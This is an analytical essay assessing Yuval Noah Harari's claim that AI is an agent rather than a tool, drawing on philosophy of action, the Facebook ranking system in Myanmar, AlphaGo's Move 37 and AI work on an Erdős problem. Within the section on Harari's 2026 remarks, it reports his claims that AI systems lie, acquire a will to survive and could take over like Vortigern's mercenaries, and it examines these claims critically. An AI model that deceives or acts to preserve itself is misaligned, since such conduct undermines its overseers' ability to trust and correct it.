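# Agent in history or tool: Yuval Noah Harari's claim about AI and the philosophical tests of agency

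## The question and the terms it depends on

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is the first technology that makes decisions and creates ideas by itself, and that it is therefore an agent in history, as humans are, whereas earlier inventions were only tools. Others reject this claim outright. Anoush Margaryan, who holds a chair in digitalisation at Copenhagen Business School, responds to Harari by name in *AI is not an agent* (2025), arguing that AI is an advanced tool, that the purposes it serves belong to the people who use it, and that it is a mistake to attribute agency to it.

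Harari, born in Israel in 1976, trained as a historian of medieval and early modern warfare and teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. General readers know him for *Sapiens* (2011), a history of the human species. He set out his view of AI at length in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks.

Harari's latest and shortest wording of the claim is "AIs are agents, not tools." He said this to a London audience on 5 October 2026, in a conversation that appears in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He defined a tool as something in our hands that empowers us, and counted nuclear energy as one because people decide whether it makes cheap electricity or kills millions. In January, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, he used the example of a knife. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026),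 he said that whoever holds a knife chooses between salad and murder, whereas AI is a knife that makes the choice itself.

However, a thing can be neither an agent nor a tool, like a storm, or arguably both, like a sheepdog that a farmer uses to move sheep but that picks out for itself the ewe that is about to bolt. Showing that AI is more than a tool therefore doesn't establish that it is an agent, and AI could still be an agent even if people use it for their own purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action notes that the question "What makes something an action?" changes depending on what action is contrasted with. Harari contrasts acting with being used, while philosophers have more often contrasted it with merely happening, and the two contrasts may classify the same thing differently.

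### What engineers call an AI agent

Most of the systems that companies now sell as AI agents have a language model at their core. A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Engineers first train it to predict text. The network takes in a passage and assigns odds to what might come next, and a training program adjusts the numbers slightly to give the true continuation better odds. Further training works by reward. People or other programs score the model's answers or attempts at a task, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To make an AI agent out of the model, engineers give it a goal in words and some software to act with, such as a web browser or a mail account. If the goal is to book a cheap train to Lyon, the model writes a request to open a timetable. A surrounding program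 carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses it to write the next request. This loop continues until the model reports that the job is done or somebody stops it. The user supplies the goal and the permissions, but the model chooses the steps, so nobody has to tell the system to look for another train if the first is full.

How much such a system does alone depends on what people allow it to do. In June 2026, Al Jazeera's *رغم وعود الاستقلالية* ("Despite the promises of autonomy") reported that most products sold as autonomous agents still worked under strict human supervision, with staff reviewing the output or stepping in after errors. Eleanor Watson, an AI researcher interviewed in the report, nonetheless says that these systems now interpret goals, choose strategies and can take actions that no human operator directly specified.

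Engineers use "agent" for any system built on this loop, so the word doesn't settle the dispute between Harari and Margaryan. The word has never implied a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, citing the Oxford English Dictionary, traces its earliest known use in English to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter. People still call bleach a cleaning agent. The word "tool" doesn't settle the dispute either. Engineers call the browser and the mail account the agent's tools, but that doesn't show that the model is a user with purposes.

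### Four questions in one slogan

Harari's slogan conflates three questions about what AI systems are, and people usually raise a practical question alongside them. People answering different questions can argue for a long time without contradicting each other.

Do AI systems act, or do they only have effects? A storm and a burglar can both break a window, but only the burglar acts in the sense that matters here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes a very broad sense of the word, in which anything that brings about a change in something else has agency, from the usual narrow sense, in which agency means performing intentional actions. Harari's claim is trivially true in the broad sense, since storms and printing presses are agents in that sense too. He needs a narrower sense to set AI apart from the printing press, as he wants to do.

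In recent philosophy, the narrow sense comes mostly from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who wrote on action in the 1950s and 1960s. They tied acting intentionally to acting for a reason, which typically means having a goal and some view of how to reach it. The burglar wants the silver and believes it is behind the window, while the storm has no wants or beliefs. An agent can also do things it doesn't intend, as long as they result from something it does intend. If a householder turns on the light and so alerts a burglar she hasn't noticed, alerting him is still something she did, because she meant to turn on the light. An unplanned result therefore does little to settle whether an AI is an agent. That depends on whether the result came from something the AI did intentionally.

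According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, some philosophers think that simple organisms can act without any inner representation of the world. This minimal agency would not need beliefs or desires of the usual kind. Margaryan sets a stricter standard than Anscombe and Davidson did. For her, an agent acts with forethought and also regulates and reflects on its own conduct, which probably rules out the sheepdog. Harari requires only that an agent make decisions and come up with new ideas. An AI system could meet his definition and fail hers, and each of them would be right by their own definition, so the definitions need defending as much as the facts do.

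If AI systems do act, we can still ask whose aims they are acting for. Ivey Business Journal's *Learning Agency in an AI World* reports that Dan Lizotte, a computer scientist at Western University in Canada, pointed to a double meaning in the word "agency" at a conference in April 2026. Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his experiments on obedience, wrote of an "agentic state" in which people carry out another person's wishes. Elsewhere "agency" often means autonomy, which is close to the opposite. Companies sell AI systems as "agentic AI", which could mean either. The system that books the train to Lyon is pursuing an aim that a user typed in, which is compatible with its acting. An estate agent also acts for someone else, the owner who wants to sell the house, but he has aims of his own too, such as earning a commission. It is a further question whether anything in an AI system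 corresponds to those aims.

A separate question for historians is whether AI is one of the parties that make history. Acting and having aims would not be enough to make it one. A sparrow building a nest acts and presumably has an aim, but histories of Europe do not include it. Having large effects is not enough either. The Black Death changed Europe more than most kings did, but historians do not explain its course by asking what the plague was trying to achieve. A historical agent, in the sense that Harari's claim requires, is a party whose actions belong in the explanation of events along with their effects. Whether AI is one depends on what it does and on what historians think explanation involves.

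How people ought to build and treat AI is a different kind of question, which facts about what AI systems are cannot settle alone. Both sides blur the two questions. Margaryan describes AI as a tool that *should* remain firmly under human control, a recommendation that someone could accept while believing that AI systems act. Harari comes close to this position. He said in London that people are still in control and can remain so if they make the right decisions. In July he told the newspaper El País that the law should for now refuse AI systems legal personality, the status that lets a company own property or sue, as Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026) reports. He and Margaryan might well support the same legislation, even though they disagree about what AI is.

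The same blurring occurs in the AI industry. On 26 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, complained of rival executives who repeat that "AI should be just a tool" but do nothing different in their products, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Amodei has a competitor's interest in the matter, but he identifies a real gap. "Should be" states a design goal, and finding out whether a product meets that goal requires examining the product.

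According to the Ivey Business Journal, Isam Faik, who teaches digital innovation at Western's Ivey Business School, argued at the April conference that people who attribute agency to machines cede power to them and spread responsibility so widely that nobody is clearly accountable. That may be a good reason to be careful about saying that AI systems act, but it isn't evidence that they don't.

### Intention, responsibility and feeling

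Philosophers distinguish intention from intentionality. An intention is what someone means to do, as when a man on his way home intends to buy milk. Intentionality is the property of being *about* something. The man's belief that the fridge is empty is about the fridge, but it isn't a plan to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* treats intending as one specific state of mind, with a special part in bringing about action, while beliefs, hopes, loves and hatreds all have intentionality. Words and pictures also have it when people use them to convey what they think. The man's shopping list intends nothing, but it is about milk because he wrote it to remind himself of milk. Philosophers call this derived intentionality.

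The distinction matters for language models because their output is plainly about things. An AI agent's message describing trains to Lyon is about those trains, at least in the way a printed timetable is. It takes a further argument to show that the system *means to* get somebody to Lyon, and that argument is easy to skip because "intentional" is the adjective for both "intention" and "intentionality". Even careful writers use the nouns loosely. When Margaryan lists "intentionality" among the marks of an agent, she seems to mean forming intentions, since even a shopping list is about something.

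Agency also differs from moral agency and from consciousness. Suppose the sheepdog pulls a neighbour's roast off the kitchen table. The dog acted, since nobody else moved its jaws, but it is not guilty of theft, and if anyone pays for the roast it will be its owner. A moral agent can be held responsible for what it does, so the dog is an agent but not a moral agent. Consciousness is having experiences, and most people suppose that the dog tasted the roast. When it later lies by the stove, full and warm, it is conscious but doing very little. Philosophers disagree about whether something could act without being conscious at all.

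Businesses that use AI agents assign blame for them roughly as we do for a dog, by holding a person responsible. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)* warns that "colleague" suggests judgment and responsibility that an AI agent lacks, while "ordinary tool" hides its ability to act across several computer systems. Luciana Rousseau, of the British firm Morson Group, proposes "delegated computational actors", which can occupy a role while somebody else is responsible for the consequences. Other managers in the article want a named person to answer for each piece of work that an AI agent does. These views are about how to run a company and carry no special authority in philosophy, but they do reveal a gap in one common argument against Harari. The fact that people remain responsible for what an AI system does doesn't show that the system did nothing, just as an owner's paying for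 a roast doesn't show that the dog didn't take it.

An appeal to consciousness also fails against Harari because he concedes the point. At Davos he said that "we have zero evidence that AIs can feel anything", at least for now, and in the July interview he distinguished intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from consciousness. He claims that AI systems make decisions, whether or not they are conscious.

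At Davos, however, Harari went further and said that AIs are obviously not persons and have neither a body nor a mind, which is harder to reconcile with his slogan. On the standard theory of action that grew out of Davidson's work, something is an intentional action only if mental states such as beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way, and a thing with no mind has no such states. Harari can answer that by "mind" he meant only the capacity to feel. Otherwise he needs a lower standard of agency than Davidson's, one that AI meets and the printing press does not.

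## Harari's argument that AI is an agent and not a tool

Harari has made his case in a book, several essays and a great many interviews, but never in numbered steps. The most compact version is one paragraph in the prologue to his 2024 book. AI, according to Harari in *Nexus*, is the first technology that can make decisions and create new ideas by itself. People stayed in charge of every earlier invention, however powerful, because they still decided how to use it. Knives and bombs are "dumb tools" that cannot choose whom to kill, whereas AI can process information and so take over the choosing. "AI isn't a tool – it's an agent", he concludes. The rest of the book supplies a theory of how societies work, and with that theory added the argument has four premises:

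1. A tool is a thing whose use someone else decides, like a knife, a printing press or an atom bomb.
2. AI makes decisions and creates ideas by itself.
3. Whatever makes decisions and creates ideas inside an information network is a member of the network, and not just a connection between its members.
4. The members of information networks make history.

Harari concludes that AI is an agent in history. An information network here means a large group of people who can cooperate because they exchange information, such as a church, an army or a state.

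Harari needs the definition of a tool only to claim that AI is not a tool, not to conclude that it is an agent. As with the sheepdog, one of these claims could be true without the other.

### The knife, the press and the bomb

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, Harari argues that people lose the power to decide how their invention is used when that invention is AI. Someone who invents a printing press decides what to print, and someone who invents an atom bomb decides which cities to bomb. AI, he says, starts to make those decisions itself, and eventually decides which new AIs to develop.

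These examples conflate two decisions that different parties usually make. One is what a thing is for, and the other is what it does in a particular case. Suppose a bank installs a program to assess mortgage applications, and the program rejects an applicant. The program made that decision, at least in a loose sense, but the bank decided to use it for mortgages and can stop using it. The present-day examples in Harari's prologue are all like this. He writes that computers already decide whether to give us a mortgage, hire us or send us to prison. In each case, somebody at the bank, the firm or the court chose to use the computer for that purpose. By Harari's own definition, these programs are still tools even if they make decisions, because someone else decides what they are used for.

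To get from such cases to the knife that chooses between salad and murder, Harari must also claim that a thing which makes enough decisions in its work ends up deciding its own use. He gave some support for this when the Noema interviewer asked whether companies could switch off an AI that became too powerful. He replied that this would work only on a very small scale. Once there are billions of AI systems in hospitals, schools and armies, nobody can shut them all down, so in practice nobody decides about their use any more. But his comparison counts against him: "How do you pull the plug on the Industrial Revolution?" Nobody could, yet steam engines and coal mines were tools, so people can lose the power to do without a technology even if it never decides anything.

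The definition of a tool is also newer than the rest of the argument. In 2023 Harari still called AI a tool. In the full text of his April essay in The Economist, which also ran as *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, he repeatedly writes of "AI tools". He already claims there that the printing press and the radio only spread human ideas, while AI can create new ones. In July he told a United Nations summit in Geneva that AI's outstanding quality was to be the first tool in history that could make decisions and come up with ideas on its own (Fortune, 2023). Taylor (2023) reports in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* that Harari said much the same in London that September, adding that atom bombs could not make decisions and that a human had decided to bomb Hiroshima.

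A year later, Harari gave the ability to make decisions as his reason for denying that AI is a tool at all. AI systems had improved in the meantime, but he doesn't appeal to the improvement. He draws a different conclusion from the same reason, so it was his definition of a tool that changed. His earlier description of AI as a tool that makes decisions was coherent, and his opponents could adopt it today without disputing any fact he cites.

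### Deciding without feeling

The second premise is true only if AI systems make decisions and create ideas "by themselves". Harari tends to include this in his definition of "AI". In a conversation with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, published with Big Think's *Yuval Noah Harari’s guidebook for navigating the age of AI*, he complained that companies now sell AI chairs, AI tables and AI coffee machines. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he said that a machine that makes coffee at the push of a button only does what people programmed it to do. To count as AI, it would have to learn, change, and ultimately make decisions and create new ideas by itself. Perhaps a coffee machine would qualify if it noticed a customer's habits and invented a new drink for her. Harari told Noema that something isn't AI if people can anticipate everything it will do.

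The premise is true by definition, because Harari would not call a system AI if it decided nothing. The factual question is whether the products that companies sell as AI meet his definition, and it isn't obvious that they do. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, so whether it "changes by itself" depends on whether a training process that engineers set up and run counts as the model changing itself. Harari rests the factual claim mostly on Facebook's algorithms in Myanmar, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the language model GPT-4. The next section checks these cases one by one.

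"By itself" could mean that nobody chose the particular result, or that nobody set the goal either. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to the book, reports a comparison that suggests Harari means the first. He thinks AI systems can make their own decisions, as soldiers do while following broad orders. A sergeant ordered to hold a bridge decides when to fire. That seems a fair use of "decide", and AI systems could plausibly meet that standard. But the general still decides what the sergeant is there to do, so the comparison doesn't support the claim that the AI takes over decisions about its own use.

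In chapter 6 of *Nexus*, Harari separates intelligence from consciousness to answer the objection that a machine cannot decide anything because it isn't conscious. He defines intelligence as the ability to attain goals, and consciousness as the ability to have feelings such as pain, pleasure and love. He thinks intelligence can exist without consciousness, although we tend to assume they go together because humans have both. He points out that bacteria and plants gather information and make quite complicated choices, apparently without feeling anything.

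If Harari is right about bacteria, the objection fails, but his reply relies on setting the bar very low. A thermostat attains the goal of keeping a room at twenty degrees, and few people would call it an agent in history. His definition also doesn't specify whose goals an intelligent thing attains. The thermostat's goal, for example, is that of whoever set the dial. Founding Fuel's *The Age of Information*, a set of notes on *Nexus*, lists among the book's claims that computers can pursue their own goals. That claim goes well beyond what the definition supports, and Harari would need separate evidence for it.

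Harari has a second answer for people who doubt that machines decide. In the Noema interview he says that he reads "AI" as short for "alien intelligence". He means that it thinks, decides and processes information in a fundamentally different way from humans, and isn't even organic, not that it comes from outer space. He first used the phrase as a warning. At the London festival in 2023 he said that people would be terrified to hear that an alien species was coming in five years to take away their control of the world, and that we were in this situation, except that the threat was coming from California. In the argument about agency, he uses "alien" to grant that AI systems work nothing like a human brain while still insisting that they decide.

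The stranger the process is, the more explanation we need of why "deciding" is the right name for it. In 2024 Harari described AI as an intelligence fundamentally unlike ours, but at Davos in January 2026 he took nearly the opposite view and suggested that its way of producing words was not so unlike ours. Some people say that a language model is just glorified autocomplete, predicting the next word in a sentence. According to Digital Watch, Harari asked whether that is "so different from what the human mind is doing". He then invited his listeners to notice the next word that popped into their minds, and asked whether they knew why it was that word and not another.

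Both could be true. Bats and birds have very different wings, yet we can say that both fly because we know what flying is apart from any particular wing. Harari would likewise have to say what a decision is apart from any particular brain or program, and the closest he comes is "attaining goals". At Davos he was careful to make his claim about thinking conditional, saying that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already thinks better than many people. He also mentioned that thoughts come with feelings, which he doesn't attribute to AI.

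### Members and connections

In Chapter 6 of *Nexus*, "The New Members: How Computers Are Different from Printing Presses", Harari distinguishes members, which make decisions and generate ideas, from connections, which only pass information between members. Clay tablets, printing presses and radio sets were connections. Before computers, according to SuperSummary's study guide, every chain of communication had to run through people. Information on one clay tablet could reach another only if somebody read the first and wrote on the second. Computers can exchange information without a person in between. A program at one bank can offer to sell euros, a program at another can buy them, and a third can register the price movement and start selling, without anyone needing to look at a screen. The study guide quotes Harari's figure that computers already make more than 90 per cent of foreign exchange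 trades.

But a machine can work without a human and still be a connection rather than a member. An automatic telephone exchange, for example, connects callers without an operator. *Nexus* contains a harder case, the story of Cher Ami, a United States Army pigeon that became famous in the First World War for carrying a message from a stranded battalion and so stopping the American guns that were shelling it. (Harari also reports the historian Frank Blazich's findings that headquarters knew the battalion's position some twenty minutes before the bird arrived, and that a different bird may have carried the message.) A homing pigeon finds its own way home, and in *Homo Deus* (2016), as Harari recalls in the prologue to *Nexus*, he counted animals among the things that absorb data and make decisions. Yet whichever pigeon carried the message was surely a connection between the major who wrote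 it and the officers who read it.

The pigeon shows that a thing can make decisions inside an information network and still be only a connection. The premise should therefore require decisions about the information itself, such as what to pass on, what to alter and what to do in response, and not only about how to deliver it. A pigeon never makes decisions of this kind, but a program that selects which posts millions of people see does, if it decides anything at all, so Harari can accept the amendment without weakening his argument.

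It is less clear whether a member of the network has to create ideas as well as make decisions. In the prologue, Harari's examples of deciding come from banks, employers and courts, while his examples of creating come from music and medicine. He writes that gramophones played our music but could not compose symphonies, and that microscopes could not synthesise new drugs. A program that scores mortgage applications doesn't create anything new. If membership takes both abilities, that program is still a connection, as is much of the software that Harari worries about. If deciding is enough, the filter that moves unwanted mail into a junk folder is a member, which sounds absurd. Harari could accept this and call the filter a very minor member. Systems built on language models are better candidates, because they can write a message and also choose whom to send it to.

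### How members make history

Harari's theory of history is mostly a theory of cooperation. In the prologue, he writes that people owe their power to working together in large numbers, and never to individual initiative. Strangers can work together because they believe the same stories. The world's 1.4 billion or so Catholics have never all met, but they all know the Bible. In chapter 2, Harari calls a story a "central connector" that any number of people can plug into.

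Harari thinks an AI system could matter in history without being clever in general. In the Noema interview, he imagines dropping the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States into the savannah, where she would be weaker than any lion. Inside the American legal system, she is more powerful than all the world's lions combined because she knows how to use that system. An AI system likewise gains its power from its position in a bank or a newsroom. The comparison is a good account of how a specialist becomes powerful, but a tax lawyer works for her clients, so it leaves open whom the power serves.

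The theory also causes a problem for the premise that members make history, because by Harari's own account the connections often have more effect. He says in the same interview that Jesus the man had a very small impact on history, while the story and image of Jesus had a tremendous one. In *Nexus* he tells a story in which Stalin rebukes his son for exploiting the family name, saying that neither of them is Stalin because Stalin is what people see in the newspapers and the portraits. Stories can change the world this much without making decisions or having ideas, so the size of AI's effects, which Harari often stresses, cannot show that AI is a member rather than a connection like the Bible.

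He therefore has to use "make history" in a narrower sense, in which the faithful who built the cathedrals made history but the story they believed did not. This sense is reasonable, but whether historians draw the line in the same place depends on how they explain events, and Harari doesn't argue for his answer. Even on his view, membership in a network only makes a party eligible to make history. He counts eight billion people as members of the global trade network, and most of them will never appear in a history book.

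### What Harari added in 2026

Harari gave his Davos speech on 20 January 2026, though Digital Watch dates the session to the 22nd. He repeated his earlier claim that AI is an agent and not a tool, this time comparing AI to a knife that can make its own decisions. He added that this knife can invent new kinds of knives, as well as new music, medicine and money. As an example, he cited a word he had heard about that day, "watchers", which AI systems had reportedly coined for the humans observing them. He gave no source, and a secondhand report of one word is weak evidence of creativity.

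A bigger addition was the claim that AI can lie and manipulate. Harari said that four billion years of evolution have shown that anything that wants to survive learns to do both, and that the last four years have shown that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive" and have already learned to lie. The argument in the prologue to *Nexus* doesn't depend on this, because a system could make decisions without caring whether it survived. The evolutionary point doesn't help him much. Even if everything that wants to survive learns to lie, a system that lies need not want to survive. It might lie because lying earned high scores in training. A will to survive would be an aim of the AI's own, and showing that an AI has one takes much more evidence than showing that it makes decisions.

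In the same session, according to the website's summary, Harari compared AI to the mercenaries of King Vortigern. Vortigern, who ruled in Britain in the fifth century, had too few soldiers to fight off the Picts and the Scots, so he invited Anglo-Saxon warriors from across the sea. They fought as agreed, but they liked the country and took it over. The story goes back to Gildas, a sixth-century British monk, and to Bede, who wrote about two hundred years later. Historians doubt much of it, but Harari uses it only to illustrate how people can invite in a helper who ends up as their master.

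Vortigern was using the Anglo-Saxons as instruments, but they were agents from the day they landed, long before they turned on him. This is a problem for the slogan "agents, not tools", because the mercenaries were both. They also rebelled because they wanted land. If AI systems want nothing, the comparison breaks down at the point where it is meant to frighten us, which may be why Harari now credits them with a will to survive.

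In the speech, Harari also called AI systems immigrants, who would arrive in every country at the speed of light, without visas and with dubious loyalties. He expected them to be loyal to a corporation or government across the ocean, probably in China or the United States, whereas the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries took Britain for themselves. Margaryan could share this worry about foreign loyalty without changing her position. She would say that a foreign company had put its tools into a country's schools and banks, and that people there should worry about the company.

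Speaking in London in October, Harari gave a new definition of a tool as something in our hands that *empowers* us. *Nexus* had also discussed empowerment, but as a result of people continuing to make the decisions. Under the new definition, a thing could stop being a tool merely by harming its owner. A slot machine, for example, doesn't empower the people who play it, but that doesn't make it any closer to being an agent.

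### Would AI be our equal?

Harari puts AI in the same category as people, as a party that decides and creates, and denies that place to every earlier invention. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he wrote that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it or compose a new holy book. So he isn't giving tools in general the same status as humans, as the sociologist Bruno Latour more or less did. Calling AI a "co-equal" of humans in history would reflect the category Harari puts them both in, but it would be a misleading summary of his view. He doesn't use the word in the 2023 essay, the Noema interview, the Davos speech or the paragraph of *Nexus* that introduces the claim.

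Harari doesn't think AI is our equal in power now, though, and he doesn't expect it to stop at equality. In 2023 he said humans would stay in control for some five, ten or thirty more years. A year later he compared ChatGPT to an amoeba and told Noema's readers that they might meet the Tyrannosaurus rex of AI by 2040 or 2050. In the 2023 essay he warns of the possible end of the "human-dominated part" of history. In *Nexus* he imagines that a curtain might one day divide all humans from "our new AI overlords", and in the guest post he describes AI as a super-predator to which humans would be easy prey if they fought among themselves. He hedges these forecasts with "might" and "potentially". He also isn't asking for equal legal standing for AI, since he opposes granting it legal personality, at least for now.

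### The wheat that domesticated people

In *Sapiens*, Harari had already described a plant as if it were an agent. He retells the beginning of agriculture from the viewpoint of wheat, which in his account was a wild grass in one corner of the Middle East and spread over the world by manipulating people into clearing its stones, pulling up its weeds and carrying its water. He concludes that wheat domesticated us rather than the other way round. If he meant this literally, a plant was acting in history some ten thousand years before AI. And since farmers made modern wheat by choosing which seeds to sow, AI would not be the first human product to act in history.

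He almost certainly didn't mean it literally. Wheat plants that suited farmers left more descendants, without any plant needing to plan anything. In the same chapter Harari calls farming a trap that people walked into through a series of small, sensible steps, without seeing where they were going. People made the decisions that benefited the wheat. On this reading, wheat is not an agent in either book in the sense that matters to *Nexus*. Harari does say in *Nexus* that plants make choices, but a wheat plant's choices are about matters like when to flower, not whether to have its weeds pulled.

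*Homo Deus* is harder to reconcile with *Nexus*. According to Harari's summary in the prologue to *Nexus*, the earlier book argued that the real hero of history has always been information, and that animals, states and markets all take in data and make decisions. If states and markets make decisions, AI is not the first human creation to do so, only the first machine. Harari's answer for corporations, which he gave at Davos, is that their decisions are really those of their executives and shareholders. This answer works less well for markets, because no single trader decides the price of wheat.

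The wheat passage undermines his definition of a tool more seriously. In *Nexus*, Harari says that all previous inventions empowered humans because we still made the decisions about using them. In *Sapiens*, he says that farming gave most people harder work and a worse diet, and that by the time anyone might have regretted it, the population was too large to go back to foraging. Each farmer could decide what to do with his own field, but nobody could decide against wheat for society as a whole. People lost control of how they lived, even though wheat makes no decisions. Harari may well be right that nobody will be able to switch off AI once it is in every hospital and army, but that is the same sort of trap. To show that AI is more than that, he has to show that it makes decisions.

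## Whether AI systems make decisions and create ideas by themselves

Harari's claim requires AI systems to make decisions and create ideas "by themselves". That could mean that no person specified what the system did, that no person foresaw it, or that the system pursued an aim that no person gave it. Even a very simple machine can meet some of these conditions but not others.

The person who designs a thermostat specifies what it will do at every temperature, and the owner can usually foresee when the heating will come on. Suppose an electrician mounts the thermostat above the fireplace, and nobody foresees that lighting a fire will switch off the heating and leave the bedrooms cold. The thermostat is still doing exactly what its design specified. Surprise alone may only mean that people didn't think through what they were building.

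Programmers give a chess program a procedure for comparing moves, not a list of moves for every position, and the program works out which move to play. Sometimes anyone can foresee its choice, for example when the opponent has left a queen undefended, but in harder positions nobody can. The engineers who built IBM's Deep Blue could not have beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov, but their machine did in 1997. They had neither specified nor foreseen its best moves, though they had given it its only aim, which was to win at chess.

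Anyone could have foreseen that the dog would steal the roast, but no person gave the dog the aim of eating it. Deep Blue's programmers gave it the aim of winning at chess but could not foresee all its moves. Unpredictability is therefore neither necessary for having an aim of one's own nor evidence of having one. It isn't enough for making a decision either, since dice give results that nobody specified or foresaw. Deep Blue is a better candidate for a decision-maker than dice because it compares possible moves and plays the one that best serves a goal.

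Harari uses more than one of these meanings. His test for what counts as AI is about foresight, and his comparison with soldiers is about who specifies the result. But his claim that AI takes over the decision about its own use seems to require that AI have an aim nobody gave it. In *Nexus* he concedes that people set the goals in two of his main cases, Facebook's algorithms and GPT-4, but says the systems had considerable autonomy in how they reached those goals.

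### Facebook in Myanmar

Harari's main example of a computer decision that changed history is Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, the army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. In 2018, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Myanmar considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. For years before the campaign, Facebook users in Myanmar had been reading posts that called the Rohingya dogs, maggots and rapists.

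According to Harari, Facebook's managers gave its algorithms the goal of increasing engagement, meaning the time people spend on the site and how often they click, comment and share. The algorithms learned by trial and error that outrage increases engagement, and nobody instructed them to spread it. He points out that the algorithms could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking lessons instead.

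A ranking system of this kind has far more posts available than anyone can read. For each post, it estimates how likely a particular user is to like, comment on or share it. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. The probabilities come from a model trained on users' past behaviour, while the company's staff choose the weights.

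One of these weights later became public. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) that from 2017 Facebook counted an emoji reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, as five likes. Suppose 10 of every 100 people shown a photograph of a temple fair would like it, and 3 of every 100 shown a false rumour about a Rohingya shopkeeper would click the angry face. The photograph would score 10 and the rumour 3 if a reaction counted as one like, but the rumour would score 15 and rank above the photograph if it counted as five. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero in September 2020, which would have reduced the rumour's score to zero.

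People at Facebook set the weight at five and later cut it to zero. However, the weighting can't explain what happened in 2016, and its effect on feeds in Myanmar in 2017 is unknown. The staff who set the weight at five also didn't choose the rumour. The system selected posts for millions of users, and no employee looked at each feed before it appeared. So Harari is right that no person at Facebook specified which posts would spread. But "the algorithms decided to spread outrage" is an overstatement, because the system ranked posts by expected engagement and did not need to treat outrage as a goal, or even as a category.

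David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, has said that he warned staff at Facebook's headquarters in 2015 that the site could play the part in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Some people at the company may not have heard or believed him, but his account makes it harder to claim that nobody foresaw the result.

The main inquiries disagree about how much the ranking system contributed. The UN mission called Facebook a useful "instrument" for people seeking to spread hate, which is close to the language of Harari's opponents. It judged the company's response slow and ineffective and asked for an independent investigation of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence. In the same year, Facebook published a review it had commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. The review also described people using the platform to incite violence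 and found that the company had not done enough to stop them.

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) supports Harari much more directly. It concludes that the algorithms of Facebook's owner, Meta, proactively amplified content that incited hatred and violence against the Rohingya. According to an internal company document that Amnesty cites, over 70 per cent of the views of a video of the anti-Muslim monk Wirathu came from people who hadn't searched for him but were offered the video by the system after watching something else. But Amnesty blames the company, whose managers chose a business model built on engagement and kept it despite repeated warnings.

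The army also deliberately used Facebook as a tool. Paul Mozur reported in the New York Times in October 2018 that as many as 700 military personnel had worked on a campaign there, setting up pages that seemed to be about pop stars and other harmless subjects and then using them to spread false and inflammatory posts. Two months earlier, Facebook had banned the commander-in-chief and removed pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers in total. None of the inquiries measured how much of the hatred reached people because of the ranking system and how much because they followed such pages, so the size of the algorithm's contribution is unknown. The algorithm ranked posts to increase engagement, an aim that managers had set.

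### Move 37

AlphaGo is a clearer case because its only intended use was playing Go. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the program, which played five games in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game (counting both players' moves), AlphaGo made a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying, and he lost the game. DeepMind's researchers later found that AlphaGo had calculated a chance of about one in ten thousand that a human would play the move.

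The estimate came from one of the program's neural networks, which engineers had trained to predict the moves of strong human players. They then had the program play against versions of itself and adjusted the network to favor moves that led to wins. They used millions of positions from these games to train another network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo began its search with moves a human might play, looked ahead at what could follow, and spent more time on moves that seemed to lead to wins. AlphaGo gave move 37 a low probability at the start of this search but rated it a good move by the end.

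No person specified the move, and nobody on the team foresaw it. If a student had found it, people would have called it an original idea. People also seem able to learn from ideas like it. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made over 71 years and found that the players' decisions became better and more novel after superhuman programs appeared.

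However, the odds of one in ten thousand don't show that the move was beyond human beings. They measure how far a move departs from the games in the training data, and people also depart from those games. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated just as unlikely, and he won that game, his only win of the five-game match.

DeepMind's staff set AlphaGo's goal by scoring a win as plus one and a loss as minus one, with nothing extra for winning by more. As a result, AlphaGo would give up points to make a narrow win safer, which puzzled some spectators. This apparent character trait came from a scoring rule that people had written. Although Move 37 is good evidence that a machine can create an idea, it is no evidence that the machine can choose the idea's purpose.

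### New ideas in mathematics

A Go move is a narrow kind of idea, and Harari's claim also covers music, medicine and holy books. Mathematics is a stronger test than any of these because a proof is right or wrong no matter who wrote it. If the problem was unsolved, the system also can't have copied a published answer, although it may have combined known results.

In January 2026, AI systems settled problem 728 on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The question concerns when one product of factorials divides another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced an argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle turned it into a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after some feedback on an initial attempt. He added that the literature already contained similar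 results proved by similar methods, and that people had needed to work out what Erdős probably meant because his wording was loose.

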